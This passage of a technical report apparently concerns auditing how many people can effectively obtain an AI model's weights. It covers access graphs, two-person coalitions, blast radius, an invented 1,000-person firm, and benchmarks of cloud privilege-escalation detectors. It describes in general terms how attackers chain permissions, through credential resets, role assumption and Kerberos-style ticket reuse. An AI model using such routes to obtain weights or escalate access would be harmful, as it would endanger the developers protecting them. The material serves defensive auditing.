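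Larger coalitions may still be manageable, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and real permission graphs may have a simpler structure. Researchers have built general-purpose solvers for such problems. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019) offers a similar test problem, which is to find the cheapest set of components an attacker could compromise to disable part of an industrial control system.

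The exact risk of theft is harder to compute than a count of who can obtain the weights, because it involves probabilities. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) considers an attacker who can abandon a failed attempt, try elsewhere and come back later. Calculating how well the best such attacker would do is NP-hard even when each joint condition involves only two controls, although this result requires very large or very precise numbers in the problem.

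### What an effective count can mean

An effective count depends on the model used for the company's permissions and the ways they can change. Two auditors can get different counts for the same company if one treats the right to edit a pipeline's code as control of its service account and the other doesn't.

A program that grants permissions could follow rules as complicated as any Turing machine's, so under the general undecidability result, an auditor can't always work out what it will do. The auditor can instead treat the ability to edit the program as control, assuming that anyone who can edit it can use every right its account holds. This may count some people who couldn't really get the weights, but it doesn't require predicting the program's behavior.

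Simplifications push the count in different directions:

| Simplification | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Leaving out reused passwords and software flaws | Too low |
| Including only some of the ways to gain permissions | Too low |
| Treating a step that needs two things as if either were enough | Too high |
| Assuming that nobody ever loses a right | Too high |
| Assuming that a program may do anything its account allows | Too high |

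An auditor who uses only simplifications that can add people gets an upper bound, and one who uses only simplifications that can leave people out gets a lower bound. Mixing the two kinds gives a number that could be too high or too low. For example, a tool that ignores joint conditions and covers only half of the ways to gain permissions might report 60 people when the true figure is 40 or 90.

A developer could avoid this by reporting two counts. The lower one would include only people for whom the auditor has confirmed a complete route to the weights. The higher one would include everyone the auditor can't rule out. Even the higher count would be an upper bound only for the kinds of access that the access model covers, since an unknown software flaw could give access to someone in neither count.

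## Building the graph, counting principals and measuring blast radius

An invented AI firm with 1,000 staff shows how to build an access graph and use it to count who can obtain a model's weights. The firm has authorized 12 researchers and one training service to copy the weights of its best model, so the nominal count is 12 people and one machine. But several other groups control something they could use to reach the weights.

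| Group | Size | What the group controls |
|---|---|---|
| Listed researchers | 12 people | Can copy the weights, as members of a researchers' group |
| Training service | 1 machine | Can copy the weights |
| Cluster engineers | 40 people | Can start jobs as the training service |
| Identity administrators | 5 people | Can edit the researchers' group |
| Help-desk staff | 8 people | Can reset the identity administrators' credentials |
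| Build pipeline | 1 machine | Can change the training service's code |
| Developers | 150 people | Any two together can change what the pipeline builds |
| Storage administrators | 3 people | Can read the encrypted file of weights, but have no key |
| Key administrators | 4 people | Control the key, but can't read the file |

Six of the cluster engineers are also listed researchers. Nobody else belongs to two groups, and the other 784 staff have no route to the weights.

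### Naming the asset and collecting the records

An auditor has to start by naming the asset and the kind of access. Here the asset is the weights of one model, wherever the firm keeps a copy, and the access is the ability to take away a usable copy. A graph of who can run code on the weights would have different edges. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) likewise begins with one concrete action, such as producing a particular signature, and splits an operation with several serious consequences into several actions. If the firm worried about a leak of the encrypted file alone, it would need a separate count.

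The auditor then collects every identity and policy relevant to the asset. AWS (2025) announced a tool for its own cloud that finds which users and roles in an organization can access chosen resources by evaluating four kinds of policy together. Identity policies specify what an account or role may do, and resource policies specify who may use a particular resource, such as a storage bucket. Service control policies and resource control policies set outer limits for the whole organization. An auditor needs all four, because omitting resource policies will miss people who have access, and omitting the outer limits will count people whom those limits block.

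Cloud policies cover only part of the firm's graph, though. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* defines an internal finding as a possible access path from a user or role to a resource the administrator selected. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says the tool doesn't report on AWS's own service principals or internal service accounts. In the invented firm, storage policies would show the researchers' group, the training service and the storage administrators. The right to start jobs appears in the cluster's settings, the right to reset credentials in the help desk's system, and the two-developer rule in the code repository.

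*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about cloud security, warns that the relations that matter are the least likely to be visible from any single interface. For example, trust between cloud accounts extends beyond the account being inspected. The auditor also needs a staff directory to match accounts to people.

### Turning rights into edges

Researchers were drawing rights as edges in a graph before cloud computing existed. *Graph models for Cybersecurity*, a 2023 survey, traces the idea to the privilege graph, the earliest type of attack graph. Each node is a set of privileges, and an edge from one set to another means that anyone who holds the first can acquire the second. The first real organization that researchers modeled this way was a rural bank with 30 employees.

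*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) stores such relations as short records. A three-part record links an identity, a permission and the thing the permission covers, such as "training service, can read, weights". A four-part record means that an identity can add a three-part record. The identity administrators' access is recorded this way because they can add accounts to the researchers' group. To find effective access, the auditor treats every record that someone could add as if it already existed.

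Many rights don't become edges, such as permission to view the researchers' group, which gives no control over it. Others require judgment. An engineer who starts a job as the training service can obtain the weights only if she can also collect the job's output. The invented firm lets engineers choose where a job's output goes, so the edge belongs in the graph. If jobs could write only to a folder that engineers can't open, and the firm enforced this reliably, the 34 unlisted engineers would have no route to the weights.

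The auditor should record the evidence for each edge. Where it is unclear who controls something, Wu and colleagues advise keeping alternative versions of the graph. Counting principals in a cautious version and a generous one gives a lower and a higher count, which a developer could report side by side.

### Marking steps that need two people

A single developer at the firm can't change what the pipeline builds, and neither a storage administrator nor a key administrator can obtain usable weights alone. An ordinary edge can't represent these limits because it starts at one node. *SPEAR* (2025), which models attacks on networks, uses edges that start at several nodes, and an attack works only if all of its starting conditions hold. In the firm's graph, one such edge would run from the encrypted file and the key together to the usable weights.

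BloodHound, a program that maps indirect routes through company networks, handles combinations more simply. It uses composite edges, which SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* describes as condensing several relationships into one connection between two nodes. This works well when an attack needs several permissions and one account holds them all. It can't represent two people who each hold half of what the attack needs, because a composite edge starts at a single node.

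The auditor needs a threshold for the developers, which any two of the 150 can meet. Wu and colleagues include thresholds in their model, so the auditor doesn't have to draw an edge for each of the 11,175 possible pairs. They then check whether the people who meet a threshold are independent by sorting the parts of a system into trust domains, each under common control, and counting each domain once. Three approvers whose accounts share an administrator may satisfy a three-person rule but add only one independent member to the coalition.

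Wu and colleagues also insist on including rarely used powers, such as updates, recovery and emergency overrides. In one of their examples, a device produces a signature when one party issues a command and another party's checks accept it, so neither can produce the signature alone. But whoever controls updates can do it alone by installing maintenance software that signs without those checks. The researchers, who work for the security company Havenlon, found a milder case in a model of the company's own protocol, where the ordinary route needs five trust domains but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three.

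### Searching, then merging accounts

Once the graph is complete, the auditor searches backward from the weights, then forward from each marked account, to list the accounts with effective access. The auditor still has to match those accounts to people.

If the six researchers who also work as cluster engineers have a separate account for each job, the firm's search finds 65 personal accounts with effective access: 12 for researchers, 40 for engineers, five for identity administrators and eight for help-desk staff. Merging the six duplicates leaves 59 people. By contrast, a single shared account represents everyone who can log in to it.

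The auditor then repeats the forward search for each person with several accounts, starting from all of that person's accounts at once, in case they give access only in combination.

AI agents need a rule of their own. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes agents that run with no active user interaction from agents that act for a user and carry that user's identity. An agent with its own identity can simply count as a machine. For an agent that runs on an employee's credentials, a workable rule has two parts:

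- The agent counts as the employee and adds no principal, unless it also has rights that the employee lacks.
- Anyone who can control the agent gets an edge to the employee's account.

The storage system can't distinguish an agent running under an employee's login from the employee, so listing both would count the same access twice. But people who can change the agent's code or instructions may be able to use the employee's rights. Suppose a listed researcher runs a coding agent under her own login, and four colleagues with no other route to the weights can edit its instructions. Those colleagues raise the count from 59 people to 63, and the agent isn't counted separately.

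It would be better to give each agent its own identity, which would make this rule unnecessary. The count of machines would rise, but a developer could then see which agents can reach the weights and cut off one agent without locking out its user. NIST notes in a post about agents that security professionals have warned against sharing credentials since passwords were introduced. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the agency's premise as treating agents as identifiable entities rather than anonymous automation running under shared credentials.

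### Twelve, 59 or 216 people

The number of people at the firm who can obtain the weights alone is

12 + (40 − 6) + 5 + 8 = 59.

The people with effective access are the listed researchers, the unlisted cluster engineers, the identity administrators and the help-desk staff. The help-desk staff are two steps removed from the researchers' group, but each of them could take over an identity administrator's account and use it to join the group. Two machines, the training service and the build pipeline, also have effective access.

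Counting coalitions of two adds the 150 developers, three storage administrators and four key administrators, for a total of 216 people. The coalitions must be minimal, meaning that neither member could obtain the weights alone. Otherwise, any employee could be paired with a listed researcher, and all 1,000 staff would count.

A search that ignores joint conditions also reports 216 people, but only because every joint condition at this firm needs exactly two people. If another route needed three, the search would include those people too. The search also treats all 216 as able to act alone, which is false for 157 of them.

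RAND proposes limiting the number of people who can copy the weights to 20. The firm's list of 12 is well within that limit, but its effective count of 59 is almost three times the limit.

### Choosing which rights to remove

To lower the effective count, the firm can look for choke points, SpecterOps's term for connections that link the rest of an environment to its most critical objects. SpecterOps notes that these are the best places to block large numbers of routes. The final edges into the weights are choke points in this sense, but the firm can't remove them without stopping its researchers or its training runs. It has to look at rights further back along the routes and count how many people would lose their only route to the weights if each right were removed.

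| Change | People who lose their only route | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop unlisted engineers from starting jobs as the training service | 34 | 25 |
| Stop identity administrators from editing the researchers' group | 13 | 46 |
| Stop help-desk staff from resetting identity administrators' credentials | 8 | 51 |

The middle change removes 13 people because the help-desk staff's access depends on the identity administrators' rights. It would be awkward, though, since somebody has to maintain the group. Making the other two changes together leaves 17 people, the 12 researchers and five identity administrators, which is within the cap of 20. The authorized list stays at 12 people, so a regulator who saw only the list would miss the most important security improvement the firm made that year.

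Both changes require a replacement for the access they remove. The engineers presumably start training jobs because their work requires it, so they would need another service account that can't read these weights. Someone also has to be able to reset an identity administrator's forgotten password. If the five administrators do this for one another, nobody new gains access.

If the help desk kept its right to reset credentials, requiring two identity administrators to approve each edit to the group would lower the effective count from 59 to 54. The five administrators could no longer act alone, but each of the eight help-desk employees could still reset two administrators' credentials and supply both approvals herself.

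After the two changes that bring the count down to 17, developers, storage administrators and key administrators can still obtain the weights by working in pairs, so the count remains 174 if it includes coalitions of two. The firm therefore meets a cap of 20 only if the cap excludes people who need an accomplice.

### Exposure, blast radius and coalition size

Inbound exposure measures how many principals can reach an asset. SpecterOps reports it as a count and as a percentage of all principals in an environment. As a percentage of staff, the exposure of the firm's weights is 1.2% according to the authorized list, 5.9% according to the effective count, and 1.7% after the two changes.

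The percentage depends heavily on what the total includes. If the firm also had 4,000 machine accounts, its 59 people and two machines would make up 1.2% of its 5,000 principals, the same percentage the list gives for staff alone. The firm could also lower the percentage by hiring people who have nothing to do with AI. A count is harder to manipulate and easier to compare with a cap.

Blast radius runs in the opposite direction, from a compromised principal to everything an attacker could then reach. SpecterOps' version, which it calls impact, counts the other principals an attacker could compromise. By that count, a listed researcher in the example has a blast radius of zero, because she can copy the weights but can't take over anyone's account. A help-desk employee has a blast radius of at least five, because she can take over every identity administrator. Yet the two matter equally for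 theft of the weights. Blast radius helps a firm decide whose account to protect across the whole company, but a cap on weight access has to be based on inbound exposure.

An auditor can also do particular harm by underestimating blast radius. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* points out that an underestimate lowers the priority of the asset that matters most, and that reach is transitive, so the auditor has to follow the graph to its end. An auditor who checked only the help desk's direct rights, for example, would find no connection to the weights.

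Two papers on Microsoft's Azure cloud define blast radius by how widely an identity's permissions spread through the organization. In *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025), it is the greatest distance between any two of the identity's permissions. *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (2025) gives the distance between permissions a and b as

d(a, b) = impact(a, b) / 2^(2D + 1).

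Here D is the depth of the smallest container in Azure's hierarchy that holds both, and impact depends on what the permissions allow. The scale runs from 0 for no permissions to 1 for permissions across the whole organization. Each level down divides the distance by four, so two permissions within one project are much closer than two in different departments.

This can help find accounts with strangely scattered rights, but it is a poor guide to who can steal one file. A service that can read only the weights, four levels down, would score 1/512 of its impact value, while one that can read harmless logs in every department could score far higher. The formula accounts for how valuable the data is only if whoever sets the impact values includes it.

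Coalition size is the number of people in a minimal coalition. At the firm, 59 people can each act alone, as coalitions of one. There are also 11,187 minimal coalitions of two, of which 11,175 are pairs of developers and 12 pair a storage administrator with a key administrator. Reporting only the smallest size would hide most of this, because it would be one even if only a single person could act alone.

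### The chance that someone is compromised

The earlier assumption of an independent 0.5% yearly chance of compromise per person turns each count into a rough risk:

| Who counts | People | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized list | 12 | 5.8% |
| Effective access now | 59 | 25.6% |
| Effective access after the two changes | 17 | 8.2% |

Joint routes also deserve attention. Under the same assumption, the chance that at least two of the 150 developers are compromised in the same year is about 17%, twice the figure for the 17 people who could act alone after the changes. The actual risk is smaller because an attacker would have to control both developers at the same time and get the change past any other checks. Still, a two-person rule gives much less protection when any two of 150 people can approve a change. The chance that at least one storage administrator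 and at least one key administrator are compromised in the same year is only about 0.03%.

Independence fails for several reasons. Staff use the same login system and similar laptops, so one flaw can affect many of them. An attacker who takes over one help desk account can also reach all five identity administrators. Attackers also choose their targets, and a person with a route to the weights is worth more effort than the average employee.

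Shared weaknesses can lower some risks and raise others. If the only threat were a single flaw with a 0.5% chance of compromising all 59 people at once, the chance of at least one compromise would be 0.5%, not 25.6%. But the same flaw would weaken safeguards that rely on two people. If it affected both the storage and key administrators, their joint risk would rise about seventeenfold, from 0.03% to 0.5%. So these percentages are useful for comparing versions of the same firm, but not for forecasting how likely a theft is.

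### The worst people to lose

*Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2022) defines blast radius as the number of datastores, such as databases and storage buckets, that at least one of k compromised users can access. In the paper's random model, the attacker knows nothing about the company's permissions and compromises users at random. In its worst-case model, the attacker knows all the permissions and picks the k users who together can reach the most datastores.

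Finding the worst k users is NP-hard because it includes set cover, a classic NP-hard problem that asks whether k sets from a collection of overlapping sets together contain every element. Kazdagli and colleagues create one user for each set and one datastore for each element, and give each user access to the datastores for the elements in their set. Some k users can then reach every datastore exactly when k of the sets cover every element, so a fast method for finding the worst k users would also solve set cover quickly.

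A greedy shortcut is to choose the user who can access the most datastores, then repeatedly add whoever contributes the most new ones. This can miss the best choice. Suppose Dana can access datastores 1, 2, 3 and 4, Eli can access 1, 2 and 5, and Farah can access 3, 4 and 6. For k = 2, the greedy method starts with Dana and ends with five datastores, whereas Eli and Farah together reach all six.

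The greedy method's shortfall is limited, however, because blast radius in this model is submodular, which means a user adds at least as many new datastores to a smaller group as to a larger group that contains it. Eli adds three datastores if nobody else is compromised, but only one if Dana already is. Blast radius also never shrinks when an attacker gains another user. These two properties guarantee that the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the true maximum. If an auditor's greedy search finds 100 reachable datastores, no choice of k users could reach more than 158.

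Kazdagli and colleagues used this method to test a program that removes unused permissions. They simulated attacks on one to three users with data from eight organizations, each with between 13 and 150 users. The program cut the average reach of a random attacker by 86% to 88% at the largest organization, but by only 8% to 22% at the smallest. It cut the reach of the worst-case attacker by 41% to 89% at three organizations and by almost nothing at two others. The researchers attribute the weak results to users with very broad access, although the worst-case test already excluded the 30% of users with the most access. If a few users can still reach nearly everything, an attacker can target one of them, so removing unused rights from most of the staff does little.

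At these sizes, the computational difficulty is mostly theoretical, because even 150 users form only 551,300 groups of three, and a computer could test them all. The greedy guarantee matters more for large companies or larger values of k.

The guarantee doesn't hold for weights protected by joint conditions. If the goal is a usable copy, a storage administrator adds nothing alone but completes the theft if a key administrator is already compromised. Her contribution grows as the group gets larger, which violates submodularity. A greedy search would find no gain from adding either administrator first and might never try them together. For a single file without joint conditions, choosing the worst k people is trivial, because any one person with a route is enough.

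### Access that changes over time

A graph drawn on one day can miss access that existed the day before. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (Sitharaman, Karim and colleagues, 2025) includes temporary access in the graph. A single edge can connect a user, several roles, a resource and a policy, and carry labels for when the access is valid. When an emergency permission expires, removing one edge can end access for everyone who relied on it, whereas an ordinary graph might need a separate deletion for each person.

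Sitharaman and colleagues also report that, in simulations with 4,000 users, their method detected privileges in 0.12 seconds, compared with 0.45 and 1.2 seconds for two older approaches. The users and policies were synthetic, so the speeds may be different at a real company. The method also doesn't find coalitions, because its edges join the several conditions behind one user's access. A count like the invented firm's also needs edges that join several people.

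*Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (Parisel, 2026) considers machine identities whose permissions keep changing. A service might usually have permission to read, but occasionally become an owner with full control. An audit on an ordinary day would rate it low-risk. Parisel instead rates it by the most powerful state in its "permission envelope", the union of all the permission states in its recurring cycle.

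Parisel tested the idea on about 100 snapshots of one large organization's Azure environment, taken over roughly a year and covering some 31,000 machine identities. Almost 89% of the groups of identities had just one permission profile at the end. But in one group of about 1,200, between 117 and 132 identities repeatedly went through cycles in which at least one change had no direct way back. Parisel didn't test whether any of these cycles led to a security incident, and the results may differ at other organizations.

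Temporary permissions matter for weights even if they are rare, because a thief needs access only once. Suppose the invented firm gives an evaluation service permission to read the weights every Monday and withdraws it every Tuesday. An audit on Wednesday would still find two machines with effective access, while a count covering the whole week would find three, along with anyone who could start jobs as that service on a Monday. However, permission envelopes may overcount. Parisel builds the cycles from changes seen in any identity in a group, so an envelope can include rights that a particular service never held. An auditor with complete logs could avoid this by rebuilding the graph after every change and listing everyone who had a route to the weights at any point in the period.

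## How accurately tools find indirect access in controlled tests

A count like the invented firm's 59 depends on the tool that finds the edges, and at a real company nobody knows the correct count in advance. Researchers therefore test tools on cloud configurations that contain a known route to extra permissions. A tool can miss a working route (a false negative) or report one that doesn't work (a false positive).

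*IAM Vulnerable*, by the penetration-testing firm Bishop Fox, is a public set of 31 test cases for Amazon's cloud, AWS. Each case has only two or three entities, such as users and roles. Bishop Fox also included some cases to provoke false positives and false negatives. To get these right, a tool has to reproduce the logic AWS uses to allow or refuse requests, which Bishop Fox calls difficult.

Some newer tests run in a real AWS account. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes deliberately vulnerable setups that a user can deploy and then attack by running a script. A successful attack shows that the route works, which is hard to confirm just by reading the configuration.

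### Five ways to gain a permission

Hu and Khurshid (2023) ran a much larger test in *TAC*. They posted the paper in April 2023, and the latest results come from its 2026 revision. They reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations to find those that can pass permissions from one entity to another, then grouped these into 219 templates. Each template has a type of source, a type of recipient and the operations that connect them.

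| Category | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Permission request | Attach a more powerful policy to your own account | 15 |
| Permission delegation | Use a deployment service to change the role that a program runs under | 149 |
| Permission inheritance | Add yourself to a group that has the permission | 6 |
| Code execution | Change the code of a program that has the permission | 42 |
| Credential takeover | Create a new access key for someone else's account | 7 |

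TAC's detector keeps adding the permissions and links an attacker could gain until it finds no new ones, as did the monotonic search that Ammann and colleagues used for networks. Hu and Khurshid illustrate this with the 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, which exposed over 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a server whose role could assume a second role, which could read the data.

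The detector takes at most 40 seconds on the largest real configuration tested, which has 251 entities. Each run checks whether one entity can gain one permission. Counting everyone who can gain that permission by running it once per entity would take just under three hours at 40 seconds each.

### What the detectors missed

Hu and Khurshid used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini to write 2,500 test cases. For each one, the model invented an organization, gave it a misconfiguration based on documented attacks, and listed the steps of the attack. The researchers checked each case by hand. The configurations have 137 entities on average, compared with 204 in two real ones from a cloud security startup.

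TAC was tested on 500 of these cases, Bishop Fox's 31 cases and the two real configurations, and compared with three public tools. PMapper traces which users and roles can act as one another. Pacu and Cloudsplaining look for known attack patterns, and Pacu has 21 of them.

| Test set | Cases | Missed by TAC | Missed by PMapper | Missed by Pacu | Missed by Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
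| Generated | 500 | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| Bishop Fox | 31 | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| Real | 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TAC's perfect score partly reflects how the researchers made the test. They drew the templates and the generated cases from the same AWS documentation and earlier studies of attacks, so a route that those sources omit would probably be missing from both the templates and the cases. The two real configurations are better evidence because nobody wrote them for the test, and both contain routes of at least five steps. But with only two configurations, a tool that missed half of such routes would still find both a quarter of the time.

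The miss rates also depend on the mix of cases. Hu and Khurshid say PMapper doesn't cover delegation, code execution or credential takeover at all. These categories contain 90% of the templates, yet PMapper missed only 12% of the generated cases. Either few of the generated cases depend on these categories, or PMapper covers more than Hu and Khurshid say. If the first explanation is right, PMapper would miss a much larger share of cases at a company where engineers mostly gain access by running code, as they might at an AI developer.

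The test doesn't measure false positives, because every case contains a real route. Hu and Khurshid credit all four tools with perfect precision, reasoning that each reports only a concrete series of permitted steps. This assumes that the tool's model of AWS is correct. If the model leaves out a rule that blocks a route, the tool can report a route that doesn't work in reality. Cloudsplaining allows more false positives in return for wider coverage, according to its *Comparison to other tools*.

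### Searching with only part of the configuration

A company may not want to show an outside auditor all its permissions, so Hu and Khurshid built a second version of TAC. The company chooses which entities to disclose, under anonymous labels. The tool then sends queries about whether a particular entity has a particular permission, and the company can decline to answer. A neural network trained on the other 2,000 generated cases selects the queries.

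With ten questions, this version missed 57% of the routes in the 500 generated cases. With 100 questions, it missed 27%, about the same as Cloudsplaining with the full configuration. Without the training, it missed 65% even with 100 questions. It found both real routes within 60 questions and all of Bishop Fox's routes within 20 questions, although the model that wrote its training data had been given the Bishop Fox cases as examples.

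In these experiments, a simulated company hid entities at random and answered truthfully whenever it answered. A real company that wanted a low count could hide the entities that matter or decline the most revealing questions. The tool reports only routes that the answers confirm, so withholding information can lower the count but cannot raise it, provided the answers are true.

### Attacks on data and partial views

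CloudLens looks for a wider range of attacks than PMapper. Kazdagli and colleagues point out that PMapper finds routes to greater privileges but can't detect data theft because it doesn't track where data is stored. CloudLens includes datastores and covers six kinds of attack, such as copying sensitive data to a public location. It uses a planner, a program that searches for the shortest series of actions that reaches a goal.

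CloudLens found 19 of Bishop Fox's 31 routes. The other 12 involve services that Kazdagli and colleagues left out to keep the search manageable. In Hu and Khurshid's test, PMapper found 22 of the 31. CloudLens covers more kinds of attack than PMapper but apparently fewer ways to gain permissions.

Kazdagli and colleagues also ran CloudLens on the AWS configurations of 14 organizations, with 29 to 1,648 users each. They found 507 non-administrator users who could carry out at least one of the six attacks if compromised. PMapper found far fewer, but it checks for only one of the six. Most of the attacks took two or three actions, one of which only marks the user as compromised, so these users often had the permissions they needed from the start. In a longer case, a user could assume one role, use it to assume another, and then obtain unrestricted permissions.

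No one knows how many users CloudLens should have found. The researchers checked most of the attacks it found by hand, which can reveal false positives but not missed routes. They had to split up some configurations that were too large for the planner's memory, and they expect a more scalable planner to find more attacks.

The figure of 507 also includes users who could only delete or encrypt data. At one organization, many users could copy out "sensitive" data, largely because almost everyone had access to a store of synthetic data for software development.

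One account can often read only some of the permission records, so *SkyEye* pools what all the tester's accounts can read, then follows each role to any others it can assume. For example, a tester might have obtained one account that can list the company's roles but need a second to read what each role permits.

SkyEye's developers say that earlier tools, including Pacu and Cloudsplaining, miss permissions because they examine each account separately and don't follow chains of roles. They compared SkyEye with six published tools on 22 scenarios, but they devised the scenarios and scoring weights themselves, so the comparison may favor the problems they built SkyEye to solve. Pooling accounts' permissions would add little for an AI developer's own security team, which can read every policy, but it could help an outside auditor who has a few limited accounts.

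### How the choice of cases affects the score

Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing pathfinding.cloud* catalogs 65 ways to gain extra permissions in AWS. Of these, 27 (42%) could not be detected by any of the open-source tools that Datadog evaluated.

A tool can also score well because its developers supplied the test cases. In haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths*, five scanners covered between 7% and 93% of 57 privilege-escalation paths, but 25 of those paths came from the catalog of the scanner cloud-audit. A different scanner, Prowler, did best on the other 32.

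The number of relationships a tool recognizes doesn't measure its accuracy either. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) advertises more than 150 relationships across over 20 resource types. That count can't be compared directly with TAC's 219 templates, because a single template can combine several operations.

### Exact analysis of direct access

Amazon's Zelkova system addresses a narrower question more rigorously. According to AWS, it translates policies into logical statements and gives them to solvers, programs that check whether a set of statements can all be true. For example, if one rule lets a whole department read a storage bucket and another denies access to contractors, a solver can establish, without testing each request separately, that no contractor in the department can read it.

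AWS's IAM Access Analyzer uses Zelkova to find access from outside an organization. When it can't determine whether a policy allows such access, it reports the policy anyway, risking a false positive to avoid missing real access.

The analyzer also checks policies daily for access from inside the organization, a feature that AWS added in June 2025. It combines the four kinds of policy described earlier with permissions boundaries, which limit what a user or role can do even if its other policies allow more. It should therefore account for deny rules better than a tool that only matches known attack patterns.

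However, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists findings about internal access only for storage buckets, DynamoDB tables and streams, and snapshots of RDS databases. For roles, encryption keys, disk snapshots and shared file systems, the analyzer checks only for access from outside. It would therefore miss internal access to a copy of the weights on a training cluster's shared file system.

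The analyzer also can't produce internal findings for an organization with more than 70,000 users and roles. Large companies could plausibly reach that limit, since one of the 14 configurations in the CloudLens study had 65,462.

The feature's internal findings appear to cover only direct grants, although AWS advertises it as a way to "evaluate all possible access" to a resource. Each finding identifies a user or role whose policies allow access. The "complex access paths" that AWS mentions are combinations of identity and resource policies, not chains of roles. The internal findings don't cover roles as resources, so if a finding lists a role, an auditor can't use them to see who inside the company could assume it.

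At the invented firm, 15 people have direct permission to read the stored weights: the 12 listed researchers and the three storage administrators. An auditor who relied on direct grants would miss 47 of the 59 people with effective access and wrongly include the storage administrators, who have no key.

### What the errors do to the count

If a tool can't recognize a type of edge, its count is the same as if the graph had no edges of that type. A tool that didn't recognize code execution would miss the invented firm's 34 unlisted engineers and report 25 people instead of 59. If it didn't recognize credential takeover either, it would also miss the eight help-desk staff and report 17. The firm would then appear to meet a cap of 20, even though 59 people could still obtain the weights.

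A tool with a 12% miss rate in a test could therefore undercount people by much more or less than 12%. It might miss nobody if everyone has another route that it does find, or most people if they all depend on one type of edge that it misses.

As with groups, a single entry for an account can represent many people, because an AWS account can contain many users and roles. SpecterOps points out that a role that trusts an account may in practice trust every principal in it, even those created after the policy was written. A tool that treats the account as one principal will therefore undercount who has access.

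Ignoring a deny rule or a condition makes the count too high. If the invented firm adds a rule that stops the 34 unlisted engineers from starting jobs as the training service, the effective count falls to 25, but a tool that ignores deny rules still reports 59.

Plerion, a cloud security company, says its access analysis doesn't support conditions based on the network, the request or the role session. Such a tool could make a developer that allows access to its weights only from an isolated network look as exposed as one that allows access from anywhere.

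If N people have effective access, and a tool misses M of them and wrongly includes F others, it reports N − M + F people. These errors can cancel, so the total may be correct even when the list of names is wrong. An auditor can reduce F by testing each reported route, but the missed people are harder to find because they don't appear in the results.

### Complete test cases and incomplete records

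In the TAC and Bishop Fox tests, the tool looks for a route within a configuration that the researchers already have. At a real developer, a tool can't find routes that depend on records it wasn't given. A tool with a perfect score on AWS permissions could still miss the invented firm's cluster engineers, help-desk staff and developers, whose rights appear in other systems. TAC's test cases also give the attacker only one starting identity, so they don't show how well a tool finds coalitions.

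A test also cannot include a kind of route that nobody has discovered. Hu and Khurshid acknowledge that AWS may add services that create new ways to pass on permissions, which would require new templates.

An auditor could check for missing records by planting, say, ten routes in the developer's real systems that lead to a dummy file stored beside the weights, without telling the people who run the tool. If they found only six, their count of people with access to the weights would probably be too low as well. Finding all ten would be weaker evidence that the count was right, because there may be kinds of routes that the auditor didn't think to plant.

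## What measurements in real organizations show about the gap

Tests on prepared configurations can't show how far indirect access spreads in a working company. Measuring that requires building the graph from an organization's own records. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon did this in *Heat-ray* (2009) for an organization with several hundred thousand users and machines. All three worked at Microsoft, and they don't name the organization.

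They studied what they call an identity snowball attack, which works like the chain of stolen credentials in Microsoft's 2015 example. When Alice logs in to her office computer, the company's login service gives that computer a digital ticket that lets it act for her without asking for her password again. An attacker who takes over the computer can use the ticket on any machine where Alice is an administrator, then collect more tickets there. The attack requires no flaw in the login service, because a computer has to be able to act for the people who use it.

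### From one machine to a thousand

The records cover eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes: 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups. About 82% of its 4,516,176 edges showed that an account belonged to a group. The rest showed logins and administrator rights.

The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to during the period. From 981 of them, an attacker could take over more than 1,000 others. The paper gives no exact figures above 1,000, for confidentiality. Since 1,000 is only about 0.5% of the machines in the graph, the published figures don't show whether an attacker could take over most of the organization.

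The graph could exaggerate the danger because it assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines. Dunagan and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 100 starting machines, in which every ticket disappeared right after the login and no login happened twice. From the median machine, the attacker still reached over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days. The graph also leaves out software flaws, which would give the attacker more routes.

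The Heat-ray program proposes which edges to remove. It estimates the benefit of removing an edge by counting how many of the shortest routes between machines cross it. It uses the proposals that an administrator has already accepted or rejected to estimate how much the removal would disrupt people's work. Over ten rounds, it made 9,000 proposals, and the researchers judged 1,745 of them practical. The number of starting machines that could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41, a reduction of 96%.

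More than half of that improvement came from 78 changes in the first round. Nine of them took administrator rights away from overly large groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 secured automated scripts that had been logging in to many machines with a powerful account and leaving that account's ticket on each one. Most later changes restricted where powerful administrators could log in.

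Simple rules did much worse, even when the researchers let each rule make as many proposals of its kind as Heat-ray did:

| Change to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Limit powerful accounts to one machine each | Over 775 |
| Remove administrator rights from 167 large groups | Over 500 |
| Apply both rules | Over 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

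Dunagan and colleagues calculated the 96% on the graph. They judged the proposals by guidelines they had developed after working with the organization's administrators, then recomputed what an attacker could reach. They doubt that the number could fall to zero, because administrators with important duties have to log in somewhere.

Heat-ray measures blast radius (how much an attacker can reach from a given starting point), whereas an effective count requires inbound exposure (how many people can reach a given target). The researchers chose not to focus on a few valuable machines, reasoning that losing thousands of ordinary desktops would also be unacceptable to a large organization. Their results therefore show that chains of access ran through nearly the whole organization, but not how many people could reach any particular file.

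### Who can become domain administrator

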